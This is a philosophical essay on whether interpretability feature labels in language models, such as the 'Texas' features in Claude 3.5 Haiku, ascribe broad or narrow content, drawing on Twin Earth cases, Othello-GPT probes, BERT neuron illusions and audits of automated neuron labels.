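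Relying on feedback has two problems. First, raters reward answers they believe or like, so the features' function might be to track what raters *think* about Texas. Second, the features probably formed during pretraining, and feedback may have done little more than leave them in place. Some philosophers of biology think selection can give a trait its function merely by preserving it. Even if this is true of networks, we would still need evidence that feedback preserved the features because they helped the model give true answers. Researchers could look for this evidence by comparing the features before and after training on feedback, especially on topics where the pretraining text is wrong.

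Inherited reference and Shea's theory therefore have different implications for a purely pretrained model such as GPT-2 XL. The model's words could refer to Texas even if its features had only the function of helping to predict text. An anti-individualist who wants to defend world-level labels for the features of every language model can't rely on feedback, and needs to show that predicting text about Texas already involves representing Texas.

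### Harding's three conditions

Jacqueline Harding turned philosophers' requirements for representation into tests in her 2023 paper "Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing". Her three conditions for saying that part of a network represents a property are, roughly:

1. **Information:** its activations carry information about the property.
2. **Use:** the network uses this information to perform its task.
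3. **Misrepresentation:** its activations can get the property wrong.

Researchers can test for information about a property by looking at activating examples or by training a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict the property from the activations. Patching gives indirect evidence, since a patch between matched prompts can change the output only if the two activations differ.

Patching and ablation are much better suited to testing use. The swap that produced "Sacramento" is strong evidence that later layers use whatever information the "Texas" features carry. But these methods may not show *which* information the network uses. Williams and colleagues describe Harding's criticism of an ablation method called iterative null space projection. Researchers train a probe for a property, remove the direction the probe relies on, and repeat until no such probe can find the property. Harding argues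 that this method can't distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from other content that merely correlates with it. For example, removing everything that reveals whether a text is about Texas would also remove much of what reveals whether the word "Texas" is likely to come next. If the model then failed to answer "Austin", either loss could be the cause.

Patching can also create something that looks like misrepresentation. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "California" features on the Dallas prompt, the model answered as if Dallas were in California. We would expect this if the features represented California and were wrong about Dallas, but the experimenters caused the mismatch themselves. Similarly, if someone pushes the needle of a fuel gauge to "empty", the driver may stop for petrol, but the needle is wrong only because it is supposed to show how much fuel is in the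 tank. Moving the needle shows that the driver relies on it, but we learn what it is supposed to show from how and why people built the gauge.

Now suppose the model makes a mistake without any intervention. Asked for the capital of the state containing Tulsa, which is in Oklahoma, it activates its "Texas" features and answers "Austin". If a patch that suppressed those features and activated a group labelled "Oklahoma" changed the answer to "Oklahoma City", that would be good evidence that the later steps worked normally and that the mistake came from the choice of state. An individualist could accept this too, since "mistake" here need only mean the step that led to the wrong answer.

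To say that the "Texas" features *misrepresented* Tulsa, we also have to say that they should have been inactive. On Shea's theory, they should have been inactive because activity on "Tulsa" doesn't help the network name the right capital, so it isn't part of what the features are for. If the training text had wrongly placed Tulsa in Texas, this reason would not apply to a purely pretrained model, because the activity would have helped it predict the text. Harding's third condition therefore depends on the network's function, which patching can't establish on its own.

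Cappelen and Dever describe a similar problem with image classifiers. Small changes to a photograph, including some that people can't see, can make a network fail to recognise a stop sign. Calling this a misclassification assumes that the network's output is about stop signs. But the network may only ever have detected some complicated property S, which most of the stop signs in its training photographs happened to share. If its output means "has property S", and the altered photograph lacks S, the output was correct.

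### The disjunction problem

Jerry Fodor called the general difficulty the *disjunction problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains it with a mental state that dogs usually cause, but that a fox causes one time in poor light. If the state represents dogs, the person has made a mistake. But if a state represents whatever causes it, we could equally say that this one represents *dogs or foxes*, and then the person was right. We could treat any apparent error the same way, so nothing would count as a misrepresentation.

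We might count only the causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light. This would exclude the fox, but even in good light, both the dog and the dog's image on the retina cause the state. We would still need a reason to say that the state represents the dog and not its image.

The same problem applies to activating examples, which don't show whether the "Texas" features represent the state, texts about it or the word "Texas". Landau and Keren argue that correlation can never settle such a question. They also cite a mathematical result by Gröger and colleagues that larger models' activations have more accidental correlations with any property a researcher might investigate. A match between a feature and a worldly property may therefore be weaker evidence in a large model than it appears.

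The functional reply is to look at what the network does with the features. On the Dallas prompt, they helped it name the capital of Texas, although the word "Texas" was in neither the prompt nor the answer. If they represented only the word, we would expect them to help the network process or predict that word instead. Landau and Keren recommend mechanistic interpretability because it can show how later components use a state. Function also helps with the fox example. If activity on "Tulsa" leads to wrong answers, it doesn't explain the network's successes, so we have no reason to say that the features represent *Texas or Tulsa*.

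This reply does much less to separate Texas from texts about Texas, since both would usually lead to the same answer. Feedback gives some reason to prefer Texas itself, since raters can check answers against a map, but pretraining gives hardly any. Philosophers have had a similar argument about frogs, which snap at small dark moving things. Where frogs evolved, most of these things were flies, so natural selection could have given a frog's visual state the function of detecting either flies or small dark moving things.

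An anti-individualist may not need to settle whether the features represent Texas, texts about Texas, or the English word "Texas", because all three would be broad contents. A text is about Texas only if it has the right relation to the state, and the word "Texas" depends on a community of speakers, since another community could use the same letters to name something else. If it is uncertain which of the three the features represent, the label "Texas" may be too specific, but that would not make their content narrow.

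The most serious alternative to a broad label is the narrow pattern over token IDs, which matches the features' activity better than anything in the outside world could. The anti-individualist's best argument against it is that it captures when the features are active but doesn't explain why activity on those inputs is useful. The model can answer questions about Texas that nobody had written when its training ended. To explain why its answers are still right, we have to mention that Austin is still the capital and that people still use "Texas" for the same state.

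Egan could add those facts without saying that the features represent them. Shea's theory makes a stronger claim, because it says the network has a feature because the feature's relation to Texas was useful in the past. This makes the anti-individualist reading more plausible as an explanation of why a network has "Texas" features and keeps getting such questions right. The reading adds much less to the explanation of why the network produced "Austin" on one particular run, since the numbers inside the network would have had the same effect whatever their history.

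## The mixed reading: causes inside the network, contents fixed partly outside it

On the mixed reading, researchers use interventions to find the vehicles and learn how they affect one another, and use labels to describe what the vehicles represent, which depends partly on things outside the network. Someone who holds this view accepts all four premises of the combination claim, taking premise 1 in its strong sense, and sees nothing wrong with combining them.

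Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, separate three kinds of evidence for the Golden Gate Bridge feature: sensitivity to the bridge, specificity to it, and causal influence. Researchers need to know what the inputs are about to show the first two, but they show causal influence by changing numbers inside the network.

### Brain cells named after motion

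Neuroscientists named and tested brain cells in a similar way long before anyone labelled features. In the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the visual cortex, more than 90% of cells respond selectively to the direction of motion. Each of these cells fires most for one direction, called its preferred direction, and neighbouring cells tend to share it.

Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, describe an experiment, led by their colleague Daniel Salzman, on whether monkeys use these cells to judge motion. It had four steps:

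1. The researchers inserted an electrode into MT and found a cluster of cells with the same preferred direction. They also found which part of the visual field the cells responded to.
2. They showed the monkey a patch of flickering dots in that part of the visual field. Some of the dots shifted together, either in the preferred direction or in the opposite one, and the rest appeared at random. The fewer dots shifted together, the harder the task was.
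3. On a random half of the trials, they passed a weak current of 10 microamps through the electrode for as long as the dots were visible.
4. The monkey reported the direction by looking at one of two lights, and got a drink if it was right about the dots.

If the monkeys relied on these cells, the current should have made them report the preferred direction more often. The researchers tested 62 sites in three monkeys and found a statistically significant effect at 30, with choices shifting towards the preferred direction at 29 of those. They calculated that the current had the same effect as making an extra 7.7% of the dots move in that direction at one site, and an extra 20.1% at another.

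The current is unlikely to have triggered an eye movement directly, without affecting how the monkey judged the motion, because the positions of the lights varied between experiments and had no regular connection with the direction of motion. In one case, two sites only a quarter of a millimetre apart had opposite preferred directions, and stimulating them biased the choices in opposite directions. Cicmil and Krug (2015) add in *Playing the electric light orchestra* that raising the current to 80 microamps removed the bias and made the monkeys worse at the task overall, perhaps because the stronger current spread to cells with other preferences.

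The same group also ran an experiment that resembles ablation. After they destroyed a small part of MT, a monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction, but it still judged the orientation of stationary stripes as well as before.

The recordings alone would not have shown what the cells contribute to behaviour. Cicmil and Krug describe a later study of MT cells that also respond to depth. Some of these cells were sensitive enough to account for how well monkeys judged fine differences in depth, but stimulating MT biased only the monkeys' coarse judgements of depth.

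### From moving dots to text

This precedent shows that a mixed method can be good science. The researchers named the cells after something outside the brain and tested them by changing something inside it. They had learned from the recordings what the cells responded to, so they didn't expect the current to show that the cells were about motion.

It is less clear that the names ascribe broad content. An individualist could say that the cells represent a shift in the image on the retina, not motion in the world. The monkeys had to keep their eyes still while they watched the dots, so the two always occurred together. Strictly speaking, nothing on the screen moved, because each dot disappeared and another appeared a short distance away. If the cells represent moving objects, they misrepresented the display, but if they represent a shifting pattern of light, they represented it correctly. The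 current would have had the same effect in either case.

Language models raise a further difficulty. Salzman and his colleagues could change the motion on the screen and reward the monkeys for judging it correctly, but interpretability researchers can change only the text about Texas, and pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a model will never learn a distinction that doesn't help it predict the next token.

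The closest match to the MT cells is therefore a feature for a kind of text, such as the keyword "namespace", because researchers can add the keyword to the input or remove it. For the "Texas" features, the precedent supports using the name of something in the world alongside an internal test, but it doesn't show that the features represent Texas. A defender of the mixed reading still needs something like inherited reference or Shea's theory to support premise 3.

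### The token and the right answer

Suppose the dots move left, the current stimulates cells that prefer rightward motion, and the monkey looks at the light for "right". Events in its brain and muscles explain why its eyes moved as they did. To explain why its answer was wrong, we also have to mention which way the dots moved, because the same eye movement would have earned a drink if they had moved right.

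"The model emitted the token 'Austin'" and "the model gave the right capital" are also different facts. The network's weights, input and arithmetic are enough to explain why it emitted the token. Whether it gave the right capital also depends on what the prompt asked, which city "Austin" names and which city is the capital of Texas.

This doesn't yet show that we need the content of the "Texas" features to explain the model's answer. A model that answered every question with "Austin" would also get this one right, and we could explain why without mentioning any features for Texas. The features matter more when we ask why a model gets the capital right for cities in dozens of states. If it does so in two steps, part of the answer is that its intermediate activations change with the state the city is in, and that later layers connect each pattern of activations with the right capital. To give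 this explanation, we have to relate the features to actual states, though perhaps we don't have to say that the features *represent* those states.

### Egan on broad questions and narrow causes

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke argued that narrowly classified states cannot explain facts that involve content, such as how people come to see that a surface slopes away from them, which psychologists want to explain. His reason was that a theory whose states have no content as part of their nature can only explain more states of the same kind.

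Egan's *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999) answers that an explanation can use states of a different kind from the facts it explains. A theory that classifies the visual system's states by the function they help to compute can add an *interpretation*, which pairs some of those states with things in the organism's normal surroundings, such as the depth of a surface. The computation would let the organism see only in some surroundings, and we need the interpretation to understand why it amounts to vision.

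Egan expects this content to be broad, since questions about vision usually concern the organism's surroundings. She argues that Marr also preferred broad contents. When a state in his theory matched something in the scene, such as the slope of a surface, he said it represented that feature. He said a state represented a feature of the image only when it had no neat match in the scene.

Egan's view is close to the mixed reading. She accepts narrowly classified states and broad contents, and she thinks we need the contents to explain how people perform tasks in the world, which gives them a more important role than a mere gloss would have. But she thinks the combination works only because the states don't have their contents *essentially*, so the same state could have had a different content or none.

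She illustrates this with an example adapted from Martin Davies. In it, one component of an animal's visual system computes depth from the difference between the images in its two eyes, and a physically identical component in another animal's auditory system computes some property of sounds. Swapping the two components would not change either animal's behavior. Egan concludes that they are the same mechanism, although one computes depth and the other a property of sounds.

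Something similar could happen in a neural network. Suppose one block of weights turns 50 activation patterns for states into 50 patterns for their capitals. An identical block in a company's network might turn 50 patterns for customers into 50 patterns for their account managers. The label "Texas" would fit a pattern in the first network but not the same pattern in the second. The mixed reading can allow this because it takes a label to describe what a pattern represents in its own network and surroundings.

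Egan also denies that a state must have one correct interpretation. The states of a visual system might happen to match the ups and downs of the stock market, but we can ignore that match because we are trying to explain vision. For Egan, "Texas" would be the right label partly because we are asking about state capitals. The mixed reading is usually the stronger claim that the features represent Texas regardless of what we are asking.

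How much Egan supports the mixed reading therefore depends on what we take premise 4 to mean. She agrees with the premise if it means that we need broad labels to explain how a model succeeds at tasks about the world, but she sides with the individualist if it means that the labels determine which internal states count as the same.

### The exclusion objection

Broad content might still seem to have no influence on the output. *Mental Causation and Mental Reality* raises this worry about thoughts of Chicago, because it seems only magic could make a person's relation to Chicago directly responsible for what they do in London.

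For the Dallas prompt, the objection is that the activations and weights are enough to produce "Austin". The features' relation to Texas is not one of those numbers, so if the numbers are a sufficient cause, that relation makes no causal contribution to the output.

This *exclusion objection* seems especially strong for artificial networks, because we can repeat the calculation that produces an output and see that it uses no facts about the features' history. But the objection also counts against explanations that individualists accept. The voltages in the computer's chips are enough to produce the output, so by the same reasoning the features would not cause it either. An individualist who explains "Austin" by groups of features therefore needs a reply to the objection too.

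### Content that ensures a cause

In *Functionalism and Broad Content*, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit reply that a property can help explain an effect without directly producing it. In an example they use elsewhere, a sealed flask cracks because the water inside it is boiling. Particular molecules crack the glass, but the water's temperature also helps explain the crack, because at that temperature some molecules were almost certain to hit the glass hard enough. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature *programs* for the effect. Similarly, a state's content could ensure that there is some suitable internal cause of the output, even if the content doesn't produce the output itself.

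This reply works well for the role of the "Texas" features. If we know that a network has a state that "Dallas" activates and that leads to "Austin", we know that some pattern of numbers in the network will produce "Austin", even if we don't know which numbers.

The reply is weaker for the broad part of the content. On Shea's theory, the features represent Texas partly because they helped the network give right answers in the past, so that content is a sign that the network contains a suitable mechanism. But the features' current role inside the network would guarantee that mechanism whatever their history.

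### Causes in proportion to their effects

Stephen Yablo replies in "Mental Causation" (1992) that a cause should be *proportionate* to its effect, neither too specific nor too general. He imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet one. The scarlet color was enough to make the pigeon peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson, so the proportionate cause is that the thing was red. Red and scarlet aren't rival causes, because being scarlet is one way of being red.

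Slightly different activation values would also have led the model to answer "Austin", so it is more informative to say that the "Texas" features were strongly active than to give the exact values.

Broad content fits the comparison less well. Anything scarlet must be red, but an activation with the same numbers could have a different content in a network with a different history. Having those numbers is therefore not a way of representing Texas in the sense that being scarlet is a way of being red. Broad content is also too specific as a cause of the token, because an internal duplicate whose features represented something else would still have emitted "Austin".

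The result changes if the effect to be explained is that the model reliably gives the right capital. The numbers alone can't explain this, because the model is right only if its intermediate states and outputs match the actual states and their capitals. A proportionate explanation has to include that match. Yablo's principle therefore supports a broad description of the causes when the effect involves the world, but not when the effect is a token.

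*Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* argues that proportionality cannot protect mental causes, or the causes that higher-level sciences describe, from the exclusion objection. *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation* argues that Yablo's reply is weaker than he thought, but that it suggests a better one based on *contrastive* causation, in which we ask why one thing happened instead of another. Contrastive causation suits activation patching, where researchers ask why a model produced "Austin" instead of "Sacramento". But that contrast is between two tokens, and differences inside the network are enough to explain it.

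A defender of the mixed reading can accept that broad content has no effect on the token and still argue that we need broad content to explain why the answers are right.

### Two networks with different directions for Texas

Both replies suggest that a label is useful if it covers many different internal causes of the same output. We can test this on two invented networks, A and B, which trained separately on English text and use the same tokenizer. Each represents a state with two numbers:

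| | Activation for Texas | Activation for California |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Network B | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |

In each network, the later layers take the dot product of the activation with each of the network's two directions and promote the capital of the state with the higher result. Replacing the Texas activation with the California one changes either network's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

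We can't describe what the two networks have in common by listing their activation values. If we copied B's Texas activation, (0.6, 0.8), into A, the dot products would be 0.6 for Texas and 0.8 for California, so A would answer "Sacramento".

The label "Texas" covers both networks. In Jackson and Pettit's terms, we use it to say that each network has some activation that will lead to "Austin". In Yablo's terms, it leaves out differences in the numbers that don't matter to the answer. But we could instead call the activation "the state that the tokens for 'Dallas' and 'Houston' produce and that promotes the token for 'Austin'". This narrow label also covers both networks and predicts the same result for the swap, so neither reply gives us a reason to prefer the broad one.

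Researchers can also compare networks without labels. Sun and Toneva test whether two networks solve a task the same way by making several variants of each, changing only parts that don't matter to the task. They then check how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's. A rotation would turn A's activations into B's. If this comparison doesn't distinguish the variants of one network from those of the other, the pair scores close to 1.

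Sun and Toneva tried their method on the task with two names, which earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models solve differently. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them. This is encouraging for an individualist, because the method grouped networks of different sizes by what happens inside them. It also picked up a difference that we would miss if we said only that both families find the right name.

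Narrow labels are harder to apply across networks that don't share an input vocabulary. Suppose a third network has trained only on Arabic text. It might also go from a city to its state to the state's capital. The label "Texas" would then apply to it, but the narrow label above would not, because the network has no token for the English word "Dallas". Sun and Toneva's method wouldn't avoid this problem by itself, because it compares how networks respond to the same sentences. We would first have to match the English sentences with Arabic ones, normally by translating them, which relies on what they mean.

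This complicates Egan's main argument for narrow classification. She holds that, other things being equal, scientists who classify states more narrowly can make more general claims. She is right about internal duplicates in different surroundings, since a narrow theory covers both and a broad one separates them. But interpretability researchers more often compare networks that differ internally but were trained on text about the same world. Across those networks, a label that mentions Texas can be more general than a narrow one.

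It doesn't follow that the label has to ascribe a content. "Responds to text about Texas and helps to name its capital" would describe the English and Arabic networks just as well as "represents Texas". An individualist could accept the longer description as part of Egan's "ecological component". There are good grounds for keeping Texas in the explanation, as the mixed reading does, but showing that the features represent Texas requires a theory of content.

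## Would the label change if only the surroundings changed?

The readings of a feature label first differ over what happens when the network stays exactly the same and only the world outside it changes. A label that ascribes broad content could become false, while one that is a gloss or ascribes narrow content would fit as well as before.

### One corpus in two worlds

Putnam's Twin Earth needs only a training run to become a case about networks:

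1. People on the two planets write exactly the same texts, character for character, although one planet's lakes contain H2O and the other's contain XYZ.
2. A team on each planet trains a network on these texts, with the same starting weights and the passages in the same order. Training is a calculation from these ingredients, so both networks end up with the same weights.
3. On any given prompt, the two networks compute the same activations.
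4. A patch is a further calculation, from the weights, the prompt and the numbers the experimenter puts in. The same patch therefore has the same effect on both planets.
5. If "water" picks out H2O on one planet and XYZ on the other, no intervention on either network can reveal the difference.

Let D be the training texts, and let s be the starting weights and the order of passages. Training gives the weights θ = T(D, s), and an intervention gives the result R(θ, p, v), where p is the prompt and v is the inserted numbers. The liquid in the lakes can affect R only through D, and D is the same on both planets.

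The first step is the easiest to doubt, because modern texts are full of chemistry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two liquids can differ in observable ways, as long as Oscar and his twin haven't observed the differences. For a network, it is enough that nobody has written about the differences. We can also drop the hidden chemistry and imagine a distant planet that matches ours in every detail, H2O included. Its people have written the same things about their Texas as we have about ours, but their word "Texas" refers to a different place.

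So patching can't establish the broad part of a label. Adding probes or activating examples wouldn't help, because they would also be the same on both planets. The evidence has to come from outside the network, mainly from knowing where its training text came from. We know roughly where Claude 3.5 Haiku's training text came from, so in practice nobody worries that its "Texas" features might be about a state on another planet.

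Labels could still have a broad part. A DNA test can't tell identical twins apart, even if only one of them owns a house. To conclude that features have only narrow content, an individualist would need a further premise, such as Fodor's claim that the contents that explain behaviour must be the same for internal duplicates.

The argument gives some support to premise 1 of the combination claim in its strong sense, because the tests treat the two networks alike. An anti-individualist could reply that each team sorts its results by facts about its own planet. But both teams would sort them the same way, so using those facts doesn't help the tests distinguish the two contents.

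### The labeller's own world

A labeller on Earth who writes "water" refers to H2O, and her twin, who reads the same passages and writes the same label, refers to XYZ. If the features have broad content, each label is correct for the network on the labeller's own planet, and neither labeller needs to know any chemistry or choose between the two liquids.

The same could be true when a language model writes the labels. The labelling model would be the same on both planets, but if a model's words inherit their reference from human writers, its word "water" would refer to a different liquid on each planet.

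This explains why a broad label can be reliable even though no test of the network could confirm all of it. But it doesn't show that the *feature* has broad content, since the difference might be only in what the labeller's word means. Suppose someone sends the weights from Twin Earth to Earth, where a labeller reads the activating examples and writes "water". If the feature represents XYZ, she has mislabelled it and couldn't discover the error from the weights. She has made no mistake if the label is only a gloss or the content is narrow.

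Mismatches on Earth are usually easier to find. A British labeller might call a feature "biscuits" when the model learned the word from American text, but she would soon find passages about biscuits with gravy. She would miss only differences that left no trace in the text.

### Othello-GPT and its change of labels

A board game is a simpler case, because we know everything about the "world" behind the text. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to continue transcripts of Othello games. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over. The game starts with four discs on the board, so a transcript needs only 60 tokens, one for each remaining square. The transcript doesn't include the rules, the colours or which squares are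 next to each other.

The main version of Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Another version, trained on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of just 0.02%, so the model hadn't simply memorised games.

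The researchers then trained probes to read the board from the activations, labelling each square "black", "white" or "empty". Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, only a little better than probes of an untrained network. Probes with an extra non-linear layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% for the untrained network.

To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this to confirm that the board representations play a causal role. Chalmers thinks it also strengthens the case that the model has states with contents such as that there is a black disc on a certain square.

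*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) found that linear probes work after all if we change the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", because the network records whether each disc belongs to the player who is about to move.

The old labels, black and white, failed because a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum. Let m be +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × t = +1 and white when m × t = −1, and no weighted sum of m and t separates the two cases. With the new labels, "mine" and "yours", Nanda and colleagues could control the model's moves simply by adding and subtracting directions.

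The labels were corrected, but neither the network nor its surroundings changed. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two sets of labels, but "mine" and "yours" better match how the network stores the information. An individualist can therefore accept the correction as easily as an anti-individualist.

### Another game with the same transcripts

Now suppose the transcripts came from a different game. The smallest change is to swap the colours, so that white moves first. The transcripts would stay the same, and so would the weights of a network trained on them. A feature that we had correctly labelled "black disc on E6" would now be active when the disc was white, but the labels "mine" and "yours" would still be correct.

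Suppose instead that one person plays alone with 64 lamps, each of which is off, red or green. She lights one lamp per turn, alternating between red and green, and lit lamps change colour by the same rules as discs in Othello. There is no opponent, so "mine" and "yours" no longer apply, although "same colour as the next lamp to be lit" still does. The lamps could also hang anywhere in a house, as long as a rulebook lists which ones count as a line. Labels such as "corner" and "row" would then not apply either.

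Only a description of structure survives: 64 items, each in one of three states, with certain lists of items that count as lines. But we can imagine a game without even this structure, in which a referee checks each move against an enormous list of permitted sequences and doesn't keep track of discs or lamps. If the transcripts were the same, the network would still compute a three-way state for each square, but nothing in the game would correspond to that state.

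The experiments on Othello-GPT are therefore strong evidence that the network tracks a state for each square and uses it to predict moves, but they don't favour the label "black disc" over "red lamp". Later work strengthens the evidence for the structural claim. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned very similar board features. They report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", which means matching the features to the board without labelled examples. But a match based on structure alone should work equally well for the lamps.

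An anti-individualist can say that the features are about Othello because the transcripts came from games of Othello. But a program generated the 20 million games and nobody placed any discs, so the relevant surroundings might be the program's memory or the game as people play it. The label "black disc" fits the game as people play it much better than it fits the program's memory.

### One BERT neuron on different datasets

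In these imagined cases, the content may change while the evidence stays the same. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes a case where the evidence changes but the content doesn't have to. The researchers looked at how individual neurons in BERT, an older language model from Google, responded to sentences from different collections of text.

The same neuron could seem to encode one simple concept in one collection and an unrelated concept in another. This also happened with linear combinations of activations, so studying directions instead of single neurons doesn't by itself remove the problem.

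Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to common text datasets, which cover only a narrow range of possible English sentences. Suppose a neuron responds to sentences about recipes, deadlines and football scores. In a dataset of cookery questions, it will look like a recipe neuron. The remedy is to test a label on several datasets.

*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) concludes from the result that none of the concepts suggested by a single dataset reflects what the neuron encodes. That is a reasonable conclusion about the labels, but it doesn't mean that the neuron's content varied, because BERT's weights and history were the same whichever dataset the researchers used.

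Informational theories of content complicate this a little. According to these theories, Chalmers explains, a state's content depends mostly on what it correlates with in its current environment, whereas in teleological theories it depends on the environment in which the state evolved or was learned. If someone used BERT only on cookery questions from now on, the neuron might count as representing recipes under an informational theory. Briefly looking at one dataset hardly changes the environment in this sense.

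Later researchers have used more varied text to reduce the risk of such illusions. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used prompts from a large mixture of datasets to study neurons that promote a particular next token. Each neuron's strongest examples came from at least two of the datasets. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

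### Labels for random networks

We can also keep the text and the labelling procedure fixed and replace the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared five versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
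- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size
- the same, but with the trained vectors for individual tokens left in place
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token, so that the same word never looked the same twice

They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a label for every feature, then used the label to judge whether passages had the right tokens marked as active.

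For the largest model, the scores from the trained and randomised versions largely overlapped. Scores from the noise control were close to chance, so the procedure doesn't give high scores to just anything. A randomised network still gives each token its own consistent pattern, and an autoencoder can find these patterns.

Some labels imply a much closer link to things in the world than the features' activations support. In one fully randomised network, a feature's label described people or things with authority or possessions, but its strongest examples were all on the token "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another feature, from a network before training, had a label that was partly about people who train others, but it was active on "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches, simulators or shoes.

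Heap and colleagues checked for this kind of feature by measuring the entropy of the tokens on which each feature was active. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. It tended to be lower in the randomised models, where features that responded to many tokens usually had labels that scored poorly. Only the trained models had features that responded to many tokens and still had labels that scored well.

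So training does make a difference that doesn't show up in the average score. The overlap was also weaker in the smallest models, and the researchers don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in a trained network. But a worldly label can score well without the network having learned to represent what it names. A claim that a feature responds to "Stark" may be true of a random network, but that network hasn't learned anything about Starkville or Tony Stark.

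In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. For 200 features from each version, they had a language model predict from the feature's label which of 100 passages would activate it. The headline scores were 0.87 for the partly random autoencoders and 0.90 for the fully trained ones, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In a test of editing facts, such as changing the country the model gives for Paris but not the language it gives, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

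These figures are less damaging than they look because the most successful baseline still had plenty of room to learn. Each of its directions could move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. When they fixed the encoder instead, only about 30% of the features had labels that scored above 0.7. Even so, a good label score is weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the network's own units.

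### Weights without a history

A random network of this kind has neither a training history nor any useful organisation. If a random number generator happened to produce the exact weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the resulting network would answer "Austin", and the California swap would make it answer "Sacramento", but nobody would have trained it.

Landau and Keren discuss a similar case from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of a person, called Swampman. Theories that base content on evolutionary history imply that Swampman's states represent nothing at first. Shea accepts that they would start without settled content, but thinks they could acquire it as Swampman interacted with his surroundings and learned from feedback.

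On a history-based theory, the accidental network's "Texas" features would not yet represent Texas, even though they would pass every patching test that the original's features pass. Ordinary use might not change this, because the weights stay fixed while a model answers questions. Further training could change it. Deciding to keep the network because its answers were right might also change it, if preserving a trait can give it a function.

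An individualist may find this absurd, since we could use the accidental network to look up capitals just as well as the original. Someone who thinks training history matters can reply that the two networks are reliable for different reasons. Training shaped the original to fit text about the world, while the accidental network fits the world by luck.

The table assumes a history-based theory for the anti-individualist and mixed readings. These two readings give the same content in every case, but the mixed reading separates that content from an internal causal explanation that duplicates share.

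| Case | Gloss | Narrow content | Anti-individualist | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, with H2O or XYZ outside | "Water" is equally useful on both planets | Same content | Different contents, so different explanations | Different contents, same internal causes |
| Othello transcripts from a game with lamps | Use whichever words readers find easier | Same content, perhaps the shared structure | Discs in one case, lamps in the other | Discs or lamps, with the same internal causes |
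| "Black/white" becomes "mine/yours" | A more useful gloss | A better description of the same content | A better description of the same content | A better account of the vehicles leads to a better label |
| One BERT neuron on different datasets | Each gloss covers too few inputs | Content unchanged, labels inadequate | Content unchanged, because the history is the same | Content and causes unchanged, evidence incomplete |
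| Features of a random network | The label summarises some inputs | At most a pattern over tokens | No learned content | No learned content, though the features still have effects |
| Trained weights that arose by chance | Same explanation as for the original | Same content as the original | No settled content at first | Same causes as the original, no settled content at first |

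## Do labels taken from inputs predict what interventions do?

A label drawn from activating examples describes when a feature is active, while an intervention shows how the feature affects the output. If the label also predicts the intervention's effect, the two halves of the combination claim describe the same thing. Otherwise, researchers may be testing something other than what the label describes.

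### An audit of GPT-4's labels

Some of the first evidence came from the labels GPT-4 wrote for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 labels that had scored at least 0.8 under the original method and checked them against new text.

A language model receives only text, so the researchers treated a label like "years between 2000 and 2003" as a set of strings that includes "2001" and "the year before 2002", although the label seems to refer to the years themselves. On average, 64% of the strings that fitted a label activated the labelled neuron, and only 50% of the strings that activated the neuron fitted its label. In the test sentences, one neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

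The original scores missed such errors because each was based on only ten passages, five of which strongly activated the neuron. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". A random passage will hardly ever contain "2001", so the label can get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

The researchers also tested whether neurons affect outputs that depend on the concept in their labels. One task was to complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". If the neurons with labels about places encode the country, copying their activations from a prompt about another country should make the model name that country's capital. On most tasks, patching the neurons with the highest-scoring labels produced the expected answer about as often as patching random neurons. Labels about numbers were the only exception.

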